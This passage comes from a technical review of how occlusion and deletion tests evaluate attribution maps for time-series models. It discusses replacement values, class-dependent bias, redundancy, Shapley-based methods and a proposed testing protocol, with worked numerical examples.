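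Noise can push the score below zero. Suppose normal series contain one pulse and are flat everywhere else. A map made with zeros marks the pulse as important and the flat parts, which are already close to zero, as unimportant. Noise over the pulse does some harm, but noise over a flat part may look like a fault. The probability of "normal" then falls faster when the analyst replaces the least important steps first. Baer and colleagues did not establish whether this happened on Wafer, but they propose the same general cause, that models learn to associate certain replacement values with certain classes.

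Their tests with constants fit that explanation. For the InceptionTime occlusion maps on Wafer, the penalised score was 0.02 when they wrote −0.5 into the series and −0.34 when they wrote −1. On the two engine datasets, a constant of 0.5 often gave the best penalised score. Replacements with high overall scores tended to have the largest class differences.

Class dependence matters most when one class is rare. About 89% of the Wafer test set belongs to one class, so an average over the whole set would mostly reflect that class. Baer and colleagues avoided this by drawing equal samples from each class, but the difference between classes remains.

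### Deletion scores against known locations

A low score for one class could mean that its maps are worse or that the test is less sensitive to them. To separate these explanations, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* uses artificial data where the location of the relevant signal is known. Each series has 150 steps of random noise with one added feature: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In class 1, the feature is either twice as high as in class 0 or twice as long (60 steps instead of 30). Combining the four features with these two differences gives eight datasets.

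The study tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion on ResNet and InceptionTime, and scored every map in two ways. The location score measures how well high importance picks out the steps that contain the feature. It is the area A under the precision–recall curve, adjusted for the share p of steps that contain the feature:

(A − p)/(1 − p).

On one measure, random importance values get a score of about 0 and perfect ones get 1. The other measure is the degradation score, which uses zeros or Gaussian noise as the replacement.

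The location score was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a map that located the feature well did not reliably do well under deletion.

Unrealistic replacement values probably don't explain all of this, because the Gaussian noise had the same distribution as the background noise used to generate the series. Most tests can't get closer to an ideal replacement.

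An accurate map can get a low location score, because a model may need only part of a 60-step feature and the map would then leave the rest blank. This probably happened with level shifts, where the maps seemed to concentrate on the points at which the level changed. The number of deletions also differed between classes in half of the datasets, because the test overwrote as many steps as the feature contained. The disagreement therefore does not show that deletion misidentifies what the model uses, but it does make a high degradation score weak evidence that a map has found the pattern that distinguishes the classes.

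### Making and testing a map with the same values

Testing an occlusion map with the replacement that produced it also biases the result in the map's favor. In a linear model, overwriting several windows lowers the output by the sum of their separate drops. A zero-masked map ranks the windows by those drops, so overwriting them with zeros in that order lowers the output as fast as possible, and the reverse order lowers it as slowly as possible. No other map can therefore achieve a higher degradation score in that test.

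The earlier linear example with windows A to D shows the effect. Its drops were 60, 28, 12 and 4 with zero, and 0, 8, −8 and 4 with the series mean. With the constant b set to zero, the original output is 104. Deleting two of the four windows in each order gives these degradation scores, in units of the output:

| Map made with | Tested with zero | Tested with series mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 64 | 4 |
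| Series mean | −12 | 18 |

Each map wins the test that uses its own replacement. Both maps are exact, so the contest only reveals which replacement the tester chose.

A deletion test that uses the same replacement values as the occlusion map has some value in a nonlinear network, because the effects of separate windows need not add up. It checks whether the drops in output measured one window at a time predict what happens as deletions accumulate. But it is not a fair way to compare the map with one from another method, or with an occlusion map that used different values.

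Readers cannot always rule out this advantage in published comparisons. Baer and colleagues made their occlusion maps with the software package TSInterpret, but neither their paper nor the synthetic follow-up states which values the package wrote into the windows. It is therefore unclear whether occlusion led on Wafer in the zero-replacement test because its maps were also made with zeros.

Šimić and colleagues ran feature ablation with Captum's default settings, which replace values with zero, and zero was also one of the best-scoring replacements in their tests. This match may have helped feature ablation, but it doesn't fully explain the method's success. For one ResNet on FordA, feature ablation also ranked first when the test carried the last value forward, with an index of 0.45 against 0.34 for second-placed DeepLIFT.

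Schlegel and Keim's results are mixed in the same way. Among the single-step replacements on FordA, occlusion ranked first with zero and both kinds of mean, and last with all the others. That pattern would fit a map made with zeros. But occlusion ranked last on FordB with zeros, so a matching replacement does not guarantee first place.

### Repeated tests in recent work

Two papers from November 2026 repeat their deletion tests with several replacements. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptTime, a classifier that divides a series into patches and describes each patch by its similarity to a set of learned patterns. It expresses these similarities as shares that add up to one, and the classification depends only on these shares.

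Their deletion test overwrites the lists instead of the raw signal. They first used zeros, but a list of zeros does not add up to one and never occurs in normal use. They therefore repeated the test on a set of brain recordings, using two valid replacements: equal shares for every pattern, and the average training list for the same position in the series.

The test deletes the patches ranked most important and measures the area under the resulting accuracy curve, so a lower score is better. With equal shares, ConceptTime's ranking scored 0.751, GradientSHAP's 0.763 and a random order 0.788. ConceptTime had also come first with zeros. With the average list, both methods again beat the random order, but Abeywickrama and colleagues do not say which of the two was ahead.

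This only modestly supports a stable ranking, because the gap between the two methods is just 0.012 and the repeat covers one dataset. On a second dataset, which records human movement, GradientSHAP led narrowly with zeros as the replacement, 0.411 to 0.418, and a different replacement might easily reverse that order. Overwriting a description of a patch, rather than the raw signal, also avoids some problems, such as jumps at the edges.

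Yeo and colleagues test explanations of five models of intensive-care records. They measure how far the prediction moves when they remove the most important measurements, and how far it moves when they keep only those. The second test is similar to deleting the least important measurements first. They try replacing the removed measurements with the training-set median or the patient's nearest observed value, and they also try leaving them out entirely.

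The three options can give very different results for the same patient. If a heart rate stays near 90, replacing one reading with the nearest one changes almost nothing, while using the median may make the patient look healthier. Removing the reading leaves a gap, which can itself be informative in hospital data.

Yeo and colleagues' method had the highest deletion score on four of the five models. Their main results replace deleted values with the nearest observed value, so those results alone don't show that the ranking holds when values are removed or replaced with the median.

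### A protocol for deletion tests

The following procedure addresses the main problems. It is written for a classifier, but for a forecasting model, the change in a chosen property of the forecast can replace the change in probability.

1. Draw the same number of test series from each class, and fix the maps before running any deletions. Hold the normalisation statistics at their original values throughout.
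2. Use the same minimum set of replacements as in an agreement test: one constant, one matched noise and one scheme that uses the surrounding signal. Include at least one that played no part in making any of the maps.
3. Repeat the earlier check with a series made up entirely of each replacement. A confident prediction also warns that the deletion test will be insensitive for series already in that class.
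4. Average each map over regions of 2% to 5% of the series length. Overwrite the regions in both orders until half the series has gone.
5. Add a random map as a control. Its average score should be close to zero, and its spread across series indicates how much a score varies by chance.
6. Calculate the degradation score and the share of series with a positive score, separately for each class and replacement.
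7. Repeat the test with regions of about 10% if the maps differ greatly in smoothness, since large regions can favour coarse maps.

Region averaging in step 4 matters because interpolation easily restores isolated time steps after they are deleted, and replacing them with zeros creates a jump on both sides of each one.

The test takes a manageable amount of computation. With 2.5% regions, testing one map on one series takes 40 reruns of the model for each fixed replacement. Using two fixed replacements and five draws of noise takes 280 reruns, so comparing three maps on 200 series takes 168,000. Averaging over many series removes much of the variation between noise draws, so a few draws per series are enough unless the analyst wants to interpret individual scores.

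Results for occlusion maps belong in a table whose rows show the replacement used to make each map and whose columns show the replacement used to test it. The analyst should compare maps using the cells where the two replacements differ and report the matching cells separately. One map can be called better than another only if it scores better in every class and under every replacement that separates accurate maps from random ones. If the order changes, the analyst should report the separate scores, because a single ranking would hide the reason for the disagreement.

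## What occlusion misses in sequential data even when replacements agree

Occlusion leaves the rest of the series in place whichever replacement value is used. The errors this causes appear in every map, so testing whether the maps agree can't detect them.

### When another part of the series does the same job

If a model outputs the largest value in a series with two equal spikes, hiding either spike changes nothing, because the other still supplies the maximum. Hiding both produces a large drop. Now suppose the model outputs the largest value plus a tenth of the last value, and the series is

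(0, 5, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 2).

The output is 5 + 0.2 = 5.2, and the series mean is 1.5.

| Steps overwritten | Drop with zero | Drop with series mean | Drop with linear interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (first spike) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–6 (second spike) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 (last value) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1–2 and 5–6 together | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The three single-window maps correlate perfectly, and all highlight only the last two steps. Gaussian noise with the series' mean and variance wouldn't reveal the spikes either. It would occasionally exceed 5, which would lower every expected drop by about 0.09.

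Adding up the drops in output from hiding one spike at a time can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two spike heights, and both are 5. Zeroing either spike lowers the output by 5, so the drops add up to 10, but zeroing both lowers it by only 5.

*TEMPSHAP* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy in a synthetic forecasting task where two channels carried equally noisy copies of the signal behind the target. When the copies correlated at 0.98, hiding them one at a time accounted for only 50% of the increase in error from hiding both.

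Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If a forecaster averages two identical copies of a signal s, replacing one with its mean of zero halves the forecast and leaves a squared error of s²/4. Replacing both leaves s². The two separate errors add up to s²/2, half the joint error. If we measure the change in the forecast instead, each copy accounts for s/2, and the two add up to the full change of s. Squared measures can therefore create this gap even in a linear model.

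### Neighbours, patches and repeated cycles

Neighbouring time steps often carry overlapping evidence. In *What Places an Action Boundary?*, Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that find actions in long videos and predict when each starts and ends. They replaced blocks of two, four or eight time steps with material from other videos. On one dataset, replacing a block changed the class score by 1.56 to 1.76 times the sum of the changes from replacing its steps one at a time. On another, the ratio was between 1.06 and 1.39. These results are consistent with overlapping evidence, but Lan and colleagues note that other nonlinear effects may contribute.

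A short window can make the most relevant part of an input look irrelevant. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) tested networks that use ultrasound clips to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They replaced the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and compared the effect with that of replacing a control region of equal area.

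Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in the two frames that an expert had traced, which moved one network's estimate by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the control region moved it by 0.0182. When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the effect was twice that of the control. In the two-frame test, the network had been able to recover its estimate from the other 30 frames.

Overlapping patches share samples, so zeroing one patch, as Su and colleagues did with brain recordings, removes little information. With 500 ms patches starting every 50 ms, overwriting 500 ms of the raw recording before the model splits it into patches would alter 19 patches and leave no intact copy of those samples.

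Repeated cycles cause the same problem over longer distances. Suppose a heart recording contains ten abnormal beats, and each adds 1 to a classifier's raw score, which starts at −4. The final score is 6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.998. Hiding one beat lowers the probability by only 0.004, while hiding all ten lowers it by 0.98. Mapping the raw score instead solves this case, because hiding any one beat lowers it by 1. It wouldn't help with the two spikes, where the second has no effect on the score until the first is hidden.

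If the beats are easy to locate, the analyst can overwrite the same part of every beat at once. This takes one rerun of the model per position in the beat. In a recording of ten beats, it also creates ten pairs of edges instead of one, so any jumps at the edges matter more.

### Varying the window length

Occlusion with a long window spreads the importance of a brief event over neighboring time steps. Suppose only one time step matters, and hiding it always lowers the model's output by D. With a window of w steps and a stride of 1, a time step at distance d < w from the event shares w − d of its w windows with it. Averaging the drops over those w windows gives that time step a score of D(1 − d/w). With a window of 25 steps, a one-step event appears in the map as a triangle 49 steps wide.

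A short window can miss a slow pattern. Suppose an alarm sounds when the average heart rate over 200 steps exceeds 80, and a patient's rate is 90 throughout. If the replacement is the training mean of 70, the alarm stops only when the window covers at least 100 steps. Any shorter window leaves the output unchanged. If the replacement is zero, 23 steps are enough, because each zero lowers the average much further. A more extreme replacement can have the same effect as a longer window.

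*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) describes this trade-off in brain recordings and settles on windows of 50 samples with a stride of 25. A single compromise leaves the reader unable to tell which features depend on the choice. To vary the length separately from the replacement:

1. Prepare one full-length replacement series, such as zeros, the channel mean or a noise surrogate, and copy from it at every window length. Interpolation and the window mean are unsuitable here because their values change with the length.
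2. Keep the centres of the windows the same at every length, and far enough from the ends for the longest window to fit.
3. Map several lengths, such as 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps.
4. Repeat the whole set with a second replacement series.

For a 500-step series, 21 centres, four lengths and two constants take 168 reruns.

Longer windows usually produce larger drops, so the analyst should compare rankings or divide each drop by the window length. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* recommends this division when spreading a segment's Shapley value over its time steps, because the steps' values then add up to the segment's total. Dividing by length can change the order of the windows. For example, a drop of 0.2 over 50 steps is 0.004 per step, while a drop of 0.1 over five steps is 0.02 per step.

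It also helps to compare the drop from a long window with the sum of the drops from the short windows that fill it, as Lan and colleagues did. A ratio well above 1 suggests redundancy inside the long window. But the short windows have more edges in total, so a high ratio is more convincing if it appears with both replacements. The ratio cannot reveal a second spike 300 steps away.

### Evidence with no single location

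Suppose a classifier detects a steady tone that runs through all 500 steps of a vibration recording. Overwriting any 25 steps with a constant lowers the tone's amplitude by about 5%, so the map is nearly flat, much like the map of a model that ignores the recording. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) make this point in *FLEXtime* about a class defined by two frequencies, which is simple to describe by frequency but spread across the whole series in time.

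The analyst can remove frequency bands instead of time windows. For each band, they take the Fourier transform, set the band to zero at both its positive and negative frequencies, transform back and record the drop. A recording with 100 samples per second contains frequencies up to 50 Hz, so dividing it into 2 Hz bands gives 25 bands and requires only 25 reruns.

Removing a frequency band is another form of zero-masking, since a real signal rarely has an empty band. Brüsch and colleagues warn that zeroing individual Fourier components can create artefacts, and that the transform allows only a fixed set of frequencies to be removed, such as whole numbers of hertz for a one-second signal. Their method splits the signal with a bank of filters and learns which bands to keep, but it still replaces the removed bands with zero. *FreqRISE* (2024) tests random combinations of frequencies and needed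 about 10,000 masks to produce good maps for spoken digits.

A frequency map has the opposite weakness, because it spreads the importance of a sharp spike over all the bands. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of evidence the model uses can make both maps with little extra work.

Neither map shows that a model relies on timing. Suppose a heart recording has beats at steps 10, 50, 90 and 130, and the model outputs the longest interval between beats, which is 40. Flattening the beat at step 50 or step 90 joins two intervals into one of 80, while overwriting the gaps changes nothing. Both maps therefore highlight the two middle beats, as they might for a model that relies on their shape.

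An analyst can distinguish the two explanations by moving a beat. Moving the second beat from step 50 to step 60 changes the longest interval to 50, but every beat keeps its shape. The analyst can do this by inserting ten flat steps before the beat and deleting ten after it. This still requires a rule for choosing the inserted values, but most rules give nearly the same result in a flat stretch.

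Checking whether a model depends on the order of events requires a similar test. Hiding either event removes the evidence for a model that requires event A before event B, and also for one that requires both in any order. Swapping the two events changes only the output of the model that depends on order.

### Effects that continue beyond the window

A recurrent network carries a state forward between time steps, so an early change can alter its response to everything that follows. Suppose such a network counts the pulses after a start signal, and the series contains the signal followed by three pulses. Hiding the signal lowers the output from 3 to 0, and hiding any one pulse lowers it by 1. The four drops add up to 6, twice the output, and the start signal appears three times as important as a pulse even though it would produce an output of 0 on its own.

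The replacement can also leave the network in an unusual state when it reaches the untouched values after the window. If the model gives an output at every time step, the analyst can plot the difference between the outputs for the original and altered inputs after the window ends. In a simple memory that keeps 90% of its state at each step, only 7% of the change remains after 25 steps. If the difference persists, the effect extends beyond the window, but the analyst can't tell from the plot whether the lost evidence or the replacement caused it.

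Level shifts are hard to remove by overwriting a window. Suppose a series is 0 in its first half and 1 in its second, and a model outputs the maximum minus the minimum. If part of each level remains visible, filling the window with any values between 0 and 1 doesn't change the output, because the series still rises from 0 to 1.

Other models use only the moment of change, as the networks in the earlier synthetic tests seemed to do. If a model outputs the largest rise between neighbouring steps, its map will be blank along most of the higher level. Even when the window covers the change, zeros only move the rise to the end of the window, so the output doesn't drop. Linear interpolation across 25 steps lowers the output by 0.96. Subtracting 1 from every step after the change removes the shift without overwriting anything, and requires one rerun of the model.

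An occlusion map also depends on which model output is measured. Lan and colleagues replaced the time steps just inside or outside an action's predicted boundary with background from another video. The resulting changes in class score were at most weakly correlated with how far the boundary moved (rank correlations between −0.30 and 0.08). To find what determines an event's predicted time, the analyst has to map changes in that time rather than in the class score.

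### Hiding windows in combination

The following table compares the number of model runs the main alternatives need for a 500-step series cut into 20 windows, excluding the original run.

| Method | Runs of the model | What it can add | Replacement problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window at a time | 20 | – | Replacement values in one window |
| Every pair of windows | 190 more | Redundancy between two windows | Replacement values in two windows |
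| Shapley values from 32 random orders | About 610 | Redundancy among many windows | Replacement values in half the series, on average |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 50, each with a gradient calculation | Effects of changing all steps together | Dependence on a baseline, and unrealistic series on the way to it |

Replacing windows in pairs would reveal the two spikes but not the ten similar heartbeats. Shapley values can account for both. The analyst starts with every window replaced, restores the windows one at a time in random order, and records the change in output at each step. Each window's score is the average change in output when it is restored, taken over many random orders.

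In the two-spike example, the spike restored first gets most of the credit, and each spike comes first in half the orders, so the two share the credit equally. With zero as the replacement, the exact Shapley values for the four windows are 2.17, 0, 2.17 and 0.87. With the series mean, they are 1.67, 0, 1.67 and 0.22. Both maps now rank the spikes above the last value, but switching from zero to the mean still cuts the last value's importance by three-quarters.

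TempShap, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in October 2026, applies this idea to every combination of time step and channel. On the synthetic data with two copies of one signal, it assigned the pair 104% of its joint value, compared with 50% for hiding one at a time. TempShap pairs each random order with its reverse, which gives exact values when inputs interact only in pairs. In the simplest two-spike case, one order gives the spikes 5 and 0 and the reverse gives 0 and 5, so averaging this one pair of orders gives the correct value of 2.5 each.

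The number of model runs grows quickly. A weather forecast from 24 hourly readings of 14 variables has 336 inputs, so one order takes 337 runs. The 32 pairs of orders that Zhao and colleagues use for their detailed profiles take 21,568 runs per forecast. TempShap also scores inputs by how much they reduce the squared error, so it can explain a forecast's error only after the actual outcome is known.

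TempShap's advantage also depends on the replacement. Zhao and colleagues ran deletion tests on three datasets with three kinds of model and three training seeds each. When they replaced deleted values with training means, TempShap's ranking beat hiding one input at a time in 26 of 27 runs. When they predicted the deleted values from the remaining ones, it did so in only 11 of 27.

The choice of which units to hide also matters. When they hid each channel's whole history at once, exact Shapley values gave the redundant pair 347% of its joint value on average. They point out that hiding an entire channel when another nearly duplicates it takes the input far from normal data.

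Faster approximations of Shapley values can lose some of the benefit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) tested DeepSHAP, which estimates these values by passing differences from a reference back through the network. As inputs became more redundant, DeepSHAP's attributions adjusted only partly and unevenly. They also changed sharply between adjacent, very similar stretches of brain recording.

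Lan and colleagues reduced the computation by using the structure of their video models. They shuffled only the steps that could strongly affect a given detection and restored everything else as one block. This and a gradient-based shortcut for wide windows cut the time for 199 detections from 36.9 hours to 3.0. With a single random order, though, the method was less accurate than integrated gradients, and on one dataset it needed 16 orders to do better.

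### Gradient methods adapted to time

In 2020, Ismail and colleagues tried to improve gradient maps of time series by combining them with occlusion. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, zeroes each time step in turn and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. At the steps that pass a threshold, it then zeroes each channel separately and multiplies the time step's score by the channel's. For 500 steps and seven channels, with a tenth of the steps passing, this requires computing 850 saliency maps. The method improved most of the gradient techniques in their benchmark, but not SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because researchers have since developed many methods specifically for time series.

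*TIMING* (2025) adapts integrated gradients, which normally scales the entire series towards zero. This preserves the relationships between time steps, so it cannot show what happens when those relationships break. TIMING keeps random segments at their original values and scales only the rest. It selects different segments at each point on the way to zero, so it needs few extra calculations and takes about 0.04 seconds per series.

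In exchange, the scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the series and the baseline. As with zero-masking, a time step that is already zero always scores zero.

TIMING also argues that many evaluations let positive and negative effects cancel, because they overwrite all the top-ranked steps at once and measure the total change in output. Suppose one map's top two steps have effects of 0.30 and −0.30 on a probability. Overwriting both leaves the probability unchanged, so the map scores zero. A map whose top two steps have effects of 0.05 each scores 0.10, although it missed the steps with the largest effects.

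The proposed alternative, cumulative prediction difference, overwrites the steps one at a time and adds up the absolute changes in the prediction. Measured on a single class's probability, the first map scores 0.60 and the second 0.10. Opposite changes no longer cancel, but the sum also includes every back-and-forth movement that the replacement itself causes, such as a jump at the edge of a newly overwritten step.

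On predictions of death in intensive care, with zeros as the replacement, TIMING scored 0.366 on this measure, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342, and hiding single values one at a time scored 0.016. With averages as the replacement, TIMING scored 0.177 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.172. This narrowed the gap between them from 0.024 to 0.005, well within the standard error of 0.011. On a dataset of boiler readings, TIMING led by a wide margin with either replacement.

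TIMING's lead did not carry over to video, where Lan and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on every measure for class scores. This was partly because its default settings left many steps of short inputs without a score. It did better at explaining the predicted start and end times, particularly when they tested it by removing evidence from an otherwise intact video.

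### From an average result to a single map

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, September 2026) examines a network trained on 174,685 grocery sales series. The network uses 90 days of sales and promotions to predict the next 16 days. Kechyn explains a forecast by starting from a neutral input and restoring groups of values in a fixed order, such as the seasonal pattern, then the recent trend, then promotions. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the actual forecast and the neutral one, but they depend on the order. If the two spikes were restored in a fixed order, the first would get all the credit for the maximum.

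To test whether attributions reflected the model's behaviour, Kechyn drew 30 series at random. The deletion test measured how much faster the forecast moved when the most important inputs were removed first than when inputs were removed in random order. The average gap was 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across series. The insertion test, which restored inputs to a neutral series, gave an average gap of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Both averages were clearly above zero, and five random seeds gave similar results. However, the rankings appear to come from a gradient-based SHAP estimate of single inputs, so the tests support the group contributions less directly.

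An average over 30 series can be precise even when the individual results vary widely. The standard error of the mean deletion gap is 0.24/√30, or about 0.04. But if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about 18% of series would have a negative deletion gap and 27% a negative insertion gap, meaning the ranking would do worse than a random order on those series.

Kechyn's analysis of promotions shows the same spread. In 40 series with both promotion and ordinary days, the average attribution on promotion days was 2.7 times that on other days. The median ratio was only 1.02, and about 20% of series had a ratio above 2. Promotion days mattered much more than ordinary days in only a minority of forecasts, so the average overstates their importance in a typical one.

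A good average result therefore supports using a method but doesn't show that its map of a particular series is reliable. If a decision depends on one map, the analyst should run the deletion test on that series and compare the result with many random orders. For a 90-day input cut into 15 regions, testing the map's order and 99 random ones takes 1,500 reruns of the model. If no more than four of the random orders move the forecast at least as quickly as the map's order, the map's ranking is better than chance at the 5% level for that series and replacement.
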